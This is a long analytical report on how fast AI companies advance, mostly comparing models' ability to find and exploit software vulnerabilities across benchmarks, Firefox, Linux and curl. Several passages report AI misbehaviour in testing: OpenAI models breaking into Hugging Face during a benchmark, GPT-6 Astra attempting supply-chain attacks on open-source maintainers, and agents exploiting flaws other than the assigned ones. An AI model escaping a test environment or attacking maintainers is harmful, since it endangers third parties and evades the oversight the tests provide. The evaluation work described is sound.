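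OpenAI's data also suggest that agents have not taken over all of the work. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what they produce, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown, so the record is not due to agents alone.

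Anthropic concluded in September that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's progress. This is compatible with the 26%. If the work that Claude "leads" took no human time and Claude gave no help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which suggests that Claude also contributes a good deal to the remaining work.

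Anthropic has an incentive to report a lot of automation and an incentive to stop short of reporting a doubling of AI progress. According to thezvi, its core plan in its prospectus is to have AI improve AI, and it claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this, so high automation figures help it sell shares. But a doubling could help trigger the lead clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which might oblige it to delay its models. METR's estimate is useful partly because METR has neither incentive.

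Accurate estimates of how much AI tools speed up each company's research would help forecast who will have the best model in a year. Suppose that two developers are level today and would each gain 10 ECI points a year without AI tools. If the tools make one developer 1.9 times as fast and the other 1.5 times, the faster one will be four points ahead after a year, twice the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so the forecast would also need an estimate for OpenAI made with the same method. The existing figures support the weaker claim that both companies are probably improving faster than they would without their own models, and that a rival with poorer tools may find them harder to catch in 2027.

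## Controlled tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities

Chips, money and researchers are only indirect evidence of how capable a developer's models are. A software flaw that a model has found is more direct evidence, but most controlled tests measure how well models exploit flaws rather than how well they find them.

### The stages of a vulnerability result

In October 2026, OpenAI used the model it later released as GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) and IT之家's *OpenAI 扫描 Linux 内核发现 948 个可提权漏洞* (2026) describe the run stage by stage:

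1. Choosing a target: AI agents picked out the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security, about 7% of the kernel.
2. Searching: other agents read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. Checking: agents tried to trigger each possible flaw on an isolated virtual machine. They succeeded with 1,724 of them, or 74.7%.
4. Rating severity: agents selected the flaws that could leak protected data or give an ordinary user full control of the machine.
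5. Building an exploit: agents wrote 1,169 exploits that gave full control. Some used the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws.
6. Reporting: human researchers review each exploit, proposed fix and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

OpenAI reported these numbers itself in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Most of the 584 candidates that failed the check depended on special permissions, unusual timing or other rare conditions, so not all were false positives. Errors in the model's analysis accounted for only 3.1%, or at most about 70 candidates.

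The run is better evidence of skill at building exploits than at finding flaws. Building exploits used about $776,000 of the $1.21 million in API credits, and searching for flaws used $317,000. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* also reports that only 588 of the 948 flaws OpenAI can claim to have exploited were previously unknown.

Most tests cover fewer stages:

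| Test | What the model starts with | What counts as success | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A description of a known flaw | A crash caused by that flaw | Checking |
| ExploitBench | A known flaw and the patch that fixed it | Up to 16 steps towards full control | Exploit |
| ExploitGym | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | Running forbidden code | Exploit |
| SCONE-bench | The code of a financial contract | Simulated money stolen | Search and exploit |
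| Anthropic's crash test | Open-source software | The most serious crash, on five levels | Search, and exploit at the top level |
| The Last Ones | A simulated company network | Completing a 32-step attack | Search and exploit, on several machines |

### What Anthropic claimed on 7 April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and claimed a large improvement in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They also reported thousands of serious flaws, the oldest of which was 27 years old. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, so Anthropic withheld most of the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that readers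 can later confirm those reports existed in April.

Anthropic used a fairly simple harness. Claude ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and separate copies of Mythos Preview searched one file each, starting with the highest-ranked files. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. Human experts checked the most serious findings.

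Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its older models in two tests. In one, the models had to write exploits for flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox, so the test did not measure discovery. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

In the other test, the models first had to search for vulnerabilities. Each had one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the resulting crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, full control of the program, ten times, and Opus 4.6 never did.

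These results suggest that Mythos Preview found a little over twice as many flaws as Opus 4.6 but was far better at exploiting them. A test that counts only finished exploits can make a moderate improvement in each step look like a sudden leap, so 181 exploits against two does not mean that Mythos Preview was 90 times as capable. For example, if an exploit needs five steps and a model's chance of completing each one rises from 35% to 85%, its chance of completing all five rises from 0.5% to 44%, a factor of 84.

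Anthropic also tested Claude's severity ratings by having contractors review 198 reports. The contractors chose the same rating as Claude in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. But severity also depends on how people set up the software. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, examined kernel flaws after the Mythos announcement and said it would rate one of them as low severity in its own products, because their standard settings already reduce the danger.

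### Two harder exploit benchmarks

No public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview in April. By late May, academic teams had built two that were. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Every model gets the same standard harness and 300 turns, and software scores the result. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so with the standard harness, though one did in two cases with a proprietary harness. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models but gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results.

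ExploitGym tests models on 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software. Its standard version gives models two hours and switches off some protections. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview's advantage was much wider on ExploitBench, where the protections stay on, so the model may have been especially strong against well-defended software.

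Mythos Preview gained control in another 69 ExploitGym tasks by using a different flaw from the one assigned. The benchmark excludes these successes because they don't show that the model could exploit the assigned flaw. Including them would have raised the model's score by 44%.

In SCONE-bench, Anthropic's own test, models also have to find the flaw. The May version has 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The real exploits of these contracts became public only after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best Claude model. It was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, and much of the difference in money came from the few that the other models failed to exploit.

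### Seven months ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into an index called the Cyber-ECI. It used a modified version of the method behind Epoch's general index. Epoch drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025 and found that Mythos Preview's April score was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

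Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, but its lead over OpenAI's model, which appeared within weeks of it, was about four months of progress at the trend's pace. The two models' intervals overlap slightly. If the errors are independent, there is roughly a nine in ten chance that Mythos Preview was really the better model on this index.

The index depends partly on Anthropic's own testing. Epoch attributes much of Mythos Preview's jump to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and network tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on the first three itself and helped create SCONE-bench. AISI is the only outside organization that ran the model on any of the four.

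### Why early comparisons showed a tie

In early May, many people thought OpenAI had already caught up. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's results on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. No earlier model had completed it.

Ten runs are too few to separate models this close. Even if both had a 25% chance of success in each run, their totals would differ about four times in five.

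The version of the model also mattered. Epoch distinguishes an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its security partners in April. The early checkpoint, which some testers had used, was very close to GPT-5.5. AISI later tested the April version, which completed a different network test, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. All other models failed every time. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded three times in total, the chance that one particular model had all three successes would be about one in ten. The result favors Mythos Preview, though not conclusively.

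Other early comparisons relied on benchmarks that were close to saturation. Epoch estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the intended flaw. The instructions also don't make clear that only the intended flaw counts, so a model can fail a task by triggering a crash through a different flaw. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 85.6% for OpenAI's specialized model and 83.8% for Anthropic's newest model. That gap is about 27 tasks, and some of it may come from how the models interpreted the instructions.

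### OpenAI's progress from June to September

OpenAI's next general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared in late June. OpenAI reported that Sol completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, a result at least this favorable to Sol would occur only about one time in 30, so the improvement was probably real. On ExploitBench, OpenAI described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. If that is correct, OpenAI took less than three months to match Anthropic's April result on that benchmark.

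Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports more modest results from outside testing. The security laboratory Irregular found Sol only slightly better than GPT-5.5, mainly on longer tasks, and Sol still struggled with well-defended targets.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for Sol, according to OpenAI figures reported in Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. But the benchmark uses old flaws, so a model may have seen some of the published exploits during training. Astra scored 39% when OpenAI tested it on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities.

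Memorization may explain part of that drop, but the newer flaws could also be harder. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes one case in which recall clearly helped. Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled and used a different known flaw. According to Socket, Astra did substantially better than Sol on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, so memorization probably doesn't explain all of its progress.

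### What GPT-6 Cyber added

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training for security work, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* gives 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. These two figures probably come from the same set-up. Comparing them with older scores is much less safe:

| Model | ExploitGym score | When published in 2026 | Origin |
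|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | May | Benchmark's creators |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | May | Run by Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | June | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | June | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | September | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | September | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | November | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | November | OpenAI |

GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high in OpenAI's test as in the creators' results. If OpenAI's conditions raised Mythos Preview's score by the same proportion, it would go from 17.5% to 34%. This is only an illustration, but it shows why comparing OpenAI's 48.5% with Anthropic's 17.5% doesn't establish that OpenAI nearly tripled Anthropic's performance.

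OpenAI's own figures are also inconsistent. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored higher on ExploitGym in June than GPT-5.6 Cyber did in November, but OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, published in August, claims that GPT-5.6 Cyber is better on that benchmark. OpenAI probably changed the test conditions in between. It may have isolated the models more strictly, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking this benchmark, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*.

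In the Linux runs, GPT-6 Cyber produced exploits for 948 flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol for 166, with what Clubic describes as the same research tool. But the October run with GPT-6 Cyber cost $1.21 million, while the July run with Sol cost $514,000. At the same rate per dollar, Sol would have reached about 392 with the larger budget, which would make GPT-6 Cyber 2.4 times as productive. Later flaws in a search are usually harder to find, so Sol would probably have fallen short of 392. The real factor is therefore probably between 2.4 and 5.7, the ratio of the raw counts.

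The two models also searched different versions of the kernel. Developers had spent about three months fixing flaws between the runs, which probably made the October search harder. The change in code therefore probably makes GPT-6 Cyber's advantage look too small, while the budget makes it look too large.

OpenAI also tested the model on a more strongly protected version of Linux, from a Google program that pays for kernel exploits. IT之家 reports that the model built 21 exploits at a cost of about $33,000. If Google accepted all of them, the rewards would total about $1.5 million. Acceptance would be outside evidence that the exploits work, since Google has no reason to pay for ones that don't.

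Part of GPT-6 Cyber's advantage over Astra comes from what OpenAI allows it to do. On a test of known flaws in business software, Astra refused every task and GPT-6 Cyber solved 95%, according to IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd*. Counting those refusals as failures would badly understate Astra's ability. The smaller gap on ExploitGym, where Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, is probably a better guide to how much the special training added.

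All of these comparisons are with OpenAI's own models. They are good evidence that OpenAI improved quickly between July and October, but weak evidence that it had overtaken Anthropic.

### Anthropic, Google and open-weight models

Anthropic had also improved since April. Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The developers published these scores themselves, but Irregular confirmed to Epoch that they are comparable between companies.

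Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero on that benchmark. Both are older than the models that took Google and Meta to the top of Arena in November, so these scores are weak evidence of how capable either company's models were by then. Mythos 5 was five months old when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic had better general models by that time.

Open-weight models were further behind. GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index, which is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' forecast in May that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available within six to 12 months. The index mostly measures exploits, so open-weight models could be closer behind in finding vulnerabilities. The start-up AISLE, for example, says that small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic presented in April.

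### Why discovery is harder to test

As of its June analysis, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It thought Anthropic's private crash test might come closest, but that test also measures exploitation.

An exploit benchmark can start with a known flaw and check whether the model gains control. A discovery benchmark has to compare a model's findings with a list of the flaws in the code, and no such list is complete for real software. Suppose a program has 20 known flaws. Model A reports 12 of them and nothing else. Model B reports 10 of them and six flaws that are not on the list. An automatic scorer would count those six as false positives and rank A ahead of B. If experts confirmed all six, B would have found 16 real flaws to A's 12.

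Tests that use old flaws also have the memorization problem. Anthropic avoided it in April by having Mythos Preview search for zero-days, which a model can't have seen in its training data. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar test, in which the model found and exploited an unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database. Such a result is convincing evidence that a model can find new flaws, but nobody knows how many others it missed. Totals also aren't comparable if rival models search different software, or search the same software after maintainers have fixed the easier flaws.

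Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building exploits, but that those models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. It thought Mythos Preview improved on them in discovery mostly by producing fewer false positives and judging severity better. That seems reasonable, although Anthropic's crash test suggests it was also somewhat better at the search itself.

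OpenAI has since used a test that comes closer to measuring discovery. Models examine web applications without seeing the source code and are scored on the share of flaws they find. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra 32.0%, according to IT-Administrator. These scores are far below the maximum, so the test can still register improvement, but OpenAI ran it on its own models, and examining a web application from outside is a different task from reading code.

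### What a fair test holds equal

A fair comparison between two developers' models would give both the same version of the same code. If the test is to find vulnerabilities, the code should also be recent, so that neither model was trained on descriptions of the flaws. The models should work separately, because fixes prompted by one model's reports would leave fewer flaws for the other to find.

An equal budget is harder to define. ExploitGym limits time, which favors a model that works quickly. A limit on spending favors a cheap model, and a limit on turns favors one that does more in each turn. The budget also has to include failed runs. Anthropic found its 27-year-old flaw in a run that cost less than $50, but the whole search took a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000, and nobody could have predicted which run would succeed.

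A test can treat models equally by giving them all the same harness, as ExploitBench does, or by letting each use the harness its developer recommends, as ExploitGym does. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Cyber did better with less guidance than GPT-5.5 Cyber did with a more elaborate harness, so a harness built for an older model may not suit a newer one. Testing each model with both a common harness and one suited to it, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with Astra, would show how much of a lead depends on the harness.

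The number of attempts can matter more than either. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 57% of cases with eight attempts and 81% with 16. AISI's average scores count single attempts, SCONE-bench allows eight, and OpenAI's own network tests allow 16. A score of 57% on one test may therefore reflect the same ability as 10% on another.

Finally, someone other than the developer should check the results. In an early Linux run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful exploits. Help Net Security reports that human reviewers found 20 of them used a different zero-day from the one assigned. OpenAI found and corrected this itself, but outsiders could not check the corrected total.

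ExploitBench came closest to meeting these conditions in 2026. It tested every model on the same flaws, with the same harness, turns and number of trials, and its creators verified Anthropic's results. But it never measured whether models could find flaws, and because Astra scored 100%, it can no longer show which of the strongest models is better at building exploits.

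## What published vulnerability counts can and cannot show

Because there is no good controlled test of discovery, people compare developers by how many flaws their models have found in real software. The best-known comparison uses Mozilla's Firefox browser, which three models searched in turn during 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found 271, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81. Mozilla assessed all three sets of flaws, so these counts are more trustworthy than most, but the searches were very different.

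### Three searches of Firefox

Anthropic ran the first search itself. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026) dates it to January, but PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* dates it to February. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 began with the part of the browser that runs websites' code and reported a serious flaw within 20 minutes. Three Anthropic researchers checked that flaw by hand. By the time they had submitted it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

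Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security. In two weeks, Opus 4.6 worked through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that the other 90 or so were not security flaws. Because Mozilla had asked for unfiltered crashes, the acceptance rate of about one in five doesn't measure how often the model was wrong.

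Mozilla ran the second search with a harness its engineers had built on top of their fuzzing system, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how it worked. Many copies of a model ran in parallel on separate virtual machines, each searching one file. When a model flagged a possible flaw, it wrote and ran a test case, so the harness could discard any that could not be reproduced. Mozilla removed reports of flaws it already knew about, and its engineers rated and fixed the rest.

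Mozilla's engineers started with Opus 4.6, which found many more unknown flaws with this harness, and later switched to Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in a typical month of 2025, so 271 was roughly a year's worth. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says the engineers used "an early version" of the model. This may have been the early checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5 in exploit tests, rather than the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April.

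OpenAI's researchers ran the third search and announced the result on 5 November, when the company released GPT-6 Cyber. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* that they found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. Clubic reports that the model produced reproducible proofs for all 81 and showed that 30 known problems were more serious than expected.

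| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of search | January or February 2026 | Before 21 April 2026 | Before 5 November 2026 |
| Who ran the model | Anthropic | Mozilla | OpenAI |
| Harness | Anthropic's, with tools for checking crashes | Mozilla's, built on its fuzzing system | Not reported |
| Effort | Two weeks, nearly 6,000 files | Not reported | Not reported |
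| High severity | 14 | 180 | 81 |
| Moderate or low severity | 8 | 91 | Not reported |
| Who rated the flaws | Mozilla | Mozilla | Mozilla |

### Different things to count

The 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found include every level of severity, while the 81 that GPT-6 Cyber found are all high-severity. Mythos Preview found 180 high-severity flaws, so the comparable counts are 180 and 81. If GPT-6 Cyber found less serious flaws in the same proportion as Mythos Preview did, its total would be about 122.

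A high severity rating also doesn't prove that an attacker could use the flaw. Mozilla gives this rating when normal behavior, such as visiting a web page, is enough to trigger a flaw. If the victim must also take unusual and complex steps, the rating is moderate. Mozilla's engineers mostly judge flaws by the kind of crash and don't usually build an exploit to test them. They assume that someone could exploit the flaw with enough effort, because checking each case would take time away from fixing flaws.

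A single high-severity flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website in a sandbox, an isolated process that limits the damage an attack can do. Several of the Mythos Preview findings that Mozilla published were ways out of the sandbox, which an attacker could use only after breaking into the sandboxed process through another flaw. To search for these, Mozilla let the model rewrite the sandboxed part of the browser, as if a break-in had already succeeded.

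Counting CVE entries would give a different ranking, because Mozilla issued 22 CVEs for the flaws that Opus 4.6 found but groups the flaws its own staff find into shared entries. Firefox 150 had three such entries, covering 316 flaws from Mythos Preview and other sources, so a CVE count would credit Mythos Preview with no more than three.

Even the figure of 271 covers only one release. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and Mozilla's staff found 111 besides the 271. They found about a third of those 111 with Mythos Preview, but the fixes went into other releases. They found another third with other models and the rest with methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview's total for the month was therefore about 308.

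The people running the models also had different advantages. Mozilla's engineers know Firefox well and chose which files to search partly on their own judgement. That knowledge probably raised Mythos Preview's count. OpenAI's researchers may have known less about the browser, but they had months of published findings to learn from.

### Searching code that others have already fixed

Firefox was also a harder target in the autumn than in the spring. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws and was still searching for more. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) says that by June the company had used its models to find critical flaws in major browsers. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security, said GPT-6 Cyber found its flaws after "multiple generations of frontier models" had helped harden the code.

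A search of patched code can find only what earlier searches missed. Suppose that a program has 400 flaws that models could find. A first model finds half of them, and the maintainers fix all 200. What a second model then finds depends on how good it is and on whether it tends to miss the same flaws:

| Second model | What it would have found in the original code | What it finds after the fixes |
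|---|---|---|
| Equally able, with independent blind spots | 200 | 100 |
| Equally able, with the same blind spots | 200 | 0 |
| Better, with independent blind spots | 320 | 160 |

All three models find fewer flaws than the first model's 200, although none of them is worse and one is much better. If the blind spots are independent, the second count is

$$n_2=p_2\,(1-p_1)\,N$$

- $N$ is the number of findable flaws in the original code.
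- $p_1$ is the share of them that the first model finds.
- $p_2$ is the share that the second model would find in the original code.

To equal the first model's count, the second model needs $p_2=p_1/(1-p_1)$. If the first model found a third of the flaws, the second has to find half of those left. If the first found half, the second has to find all the rest, and if the first found more than half, no second model can equal its count. New code brings new flaws, which helps the later model a little. Firefox changed a good deal between April and November, so GPT-6 Cyber may have benefited.

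### Capture and recapture

Biologists have a method for estimating how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later they catch a second batch. If many of the second batch have marks, the lake probably doesn't contain many more fish than the biologists have already caught. The same method can estimate the number of flaws in a program when two models search the same version separately:

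$$N\approx\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

- $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of flaws that the two models find.
- $m$ is the number that both find.

In the invented program, two equally able models with independent blind spots would each find 200 flaws in the original code, with 100 in common. The estimate is 200 × 200 / 100 = 400, which is correct. It also shows that each model found about half of the flaws, which you can't tell from the two counts alone.

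The estimate is too low if the models tend to find the same flaws. If both find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, they might have 160 in common. The formula would then give 250, even though the program still has 400. This error is likely because models from different developers learn from much of the same public text and code.

The Firefox searches don't provide a usable value for the overlap, $m$. Before GPT-6 Cyber's search, Mozilla fixed the flaws Mythos Preview had found, so the overlap would be close to zero even if the two models had identical abilities. It is as if the biologists had kept the marked fish instead of putting them back. The 30 known problems that GPT-6 Cyber reassessed can't be used as the overlap either, because nobody has said which of them Mythos Preview had found.

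Biologists also have a formula for estimating how many fish were in a lake when they remove the fish they catch, $N\approx n_1^2/(n_1-n_2)$. Applied to the 180 and 81 high-severity flaws, it gives about 327 in total. But the formula assumes that each search had the same chance of catching any fish still in the lake. For Firefox, that would mean assuming that the two models, with their budgets, were equally good at finding flaws, which is what the counts were supposed to test.

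Without that assumption, the same counts can make either model look better at finding flaws. If Firefox had 300 high-severity flaws that models could find, Mythos Preview found 60% of them and GPT-6 Cyber found 68% of the remaining 120. If it had 600, Mythos Preview found 30% and GPT-6 Cyber found 19% of the remaining 420. Both calculations leave out new code and flaws that Mozilla fixed for other reasons between the two searches.

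Mozilla could measure the overlap by giving both models the same new version of Firefox and fixing nothing until both have finished.

### Project Glasswing and the size of the search

A larger budget can raise a vulnerability count as easily as a better model can. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that maintain important software, such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

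Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 notable organizations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected both figures to rise further, because CVE entries often appear some time after a vulnerability is discovered.

The increase in published vulnerabilities began when Mythos Preview arrived, but spending on finding them rose at the same time. Epoch points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally large search. OpenAI's Daybreak program, which also helps organizations secure their software, added to the spending.

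If each doubling of a search's budget brought 50% more flaws, a roughly ninefold increase in budget would produce May's figure with no improvement in the model. The 21 organizations have not published what they spent on AI searches before April, but many probably spent little compared with what Glasswing made available, so a ninefold increase is plausible.

The organizations' own accounts only partly settle the matter. Amazon's cloud division said Mythos Preview was better than previous models and had helped it improve some of its best-tested systems. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but this included OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Both companies received free credits from Anthropic, which gives them some reason to speak well of its models.

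Mozilla credits both the models and the harness. Its engineers say the models became much more capable and that they themselves became much better at directing the models and filtering out bad reports. The monthly figures fit this account. In February and March, before the Mythos Preview fixes in Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 60 to 70 security flaws a month, two or three times the monthly rate in 2025. Part of that rise came from flaws Anthropic had reported. The number jumped to 423 in April, when Mozilla had both a stronger model and a harness it could run on many machines at once.

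According to Mozilla, switching models is trivial once the harness is ready, and each better model improved the whole process, including finding possible flaws, writing test cases and explaining what was wrong. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at this work, because Mozilla's engineers used both. But Mozilla has not published how many flaws each model found in the same files at the same cost.

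Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox, 12 times the 22 that Opus 4.6 found in Anthropic's search. In Anthropic's crash test, where both models had one attempt at each target, the ratio was a little over two to one. That test used other software and counted crashes of all kinds, so the ratio for Firefox under equal conditions could well be higher. Still, much of the difference between 271 and 22 probably came from the size of the search and the quality of the harness.

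### One confirmed flaw in curl

Skeptics often cite the result from curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and billions of other devices. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, accepted an offer to try Mythos Preview but never received access. Someone else ran the model on curl's code and sent him the report on 6 May. Stenberg describes these events in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

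The model had searched 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one and rated it low severity. Three others were false positives that described limitations curl already documents, and one was an ordinary bug, which Epoch AI also counts as a false positive. The model also reported about twenty ordinary bugs, and Stenberg thought barely any of these reports were mistaken.

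Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was more effective or more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools, though he allowed that it might be a little better, or much better on other software. He considers AI tools in general significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional code analyzer.

The usual reply is that other AI tools had already searched curl. In the eight to ten months before the scan, tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, probably including a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg says the first tools had more and easier bugs to find. Epoch AI goes further and infers that earlier tools seem to have found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

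The reply is right about the easy flaws, but curl still had many others. By late May, the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. One was presumably the Mythos Preview flaw, so other people had found about eleven that the scan missed or its report left out. In May, curl's maintainers expected the next release to bring the total for 2026 to about thirty. By November, they had confirmed 81. Some of the later flaws may be in new code, and finding others may have required later models, but the code is unlikely to have been nearly free of flaws in May.

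A better explanation is that the search was small. Stenberg describes one scan, and he doesn't say how long it ran or what it cost. Few of the ordinary bugs the model reported were false positives, so he guesses that it had a high threshold for reporting a problem. The curl result is therefore good evidence that a single scan with Mythos Preview could miss many flaws, but weaker evidence that the model was no better than its predecessors, because nobody ran an older model on the same code with the same budget.

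A second search shows how much a count depends on who judges the findings. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches important open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. As far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses. He reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity, classed 36 findings as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report described the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

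Curl's maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability because they could not keep up with reports. If ten of the 36 ordinary bugs had met the old standard, the same search would have produced 15 vulnerabilities instead of five. A developer whose model searched curl in May would have had an advantage over one whose model searched it in November, even if both models reported the same problems.

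### Eight small models and one isolated function

AISLE, one of the companies whose tools had searched curl, published the most direct challenge to Anthropic's claims. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Fort, tested whether small, cheap models could recognize flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. The main example was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let strangers take full control of machines sharing files over a network.

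Fort gave eight models the function that contained the flaw, explained where its input came from and asked them to look for security problems. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

The second example, a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, was much harder because recognizing it takes careful reasoning about how a computer handles very large numbers. Only one of the eight models explained it fully, and one more explained part of it. Another, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, rated the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort calls this pattern jagged because a model that does well on one security task may do badly on the next, and the ranking of the models changed completely from task to task.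 He concludes that a company's advantage lies in the system around the model and the expertise built into that system.

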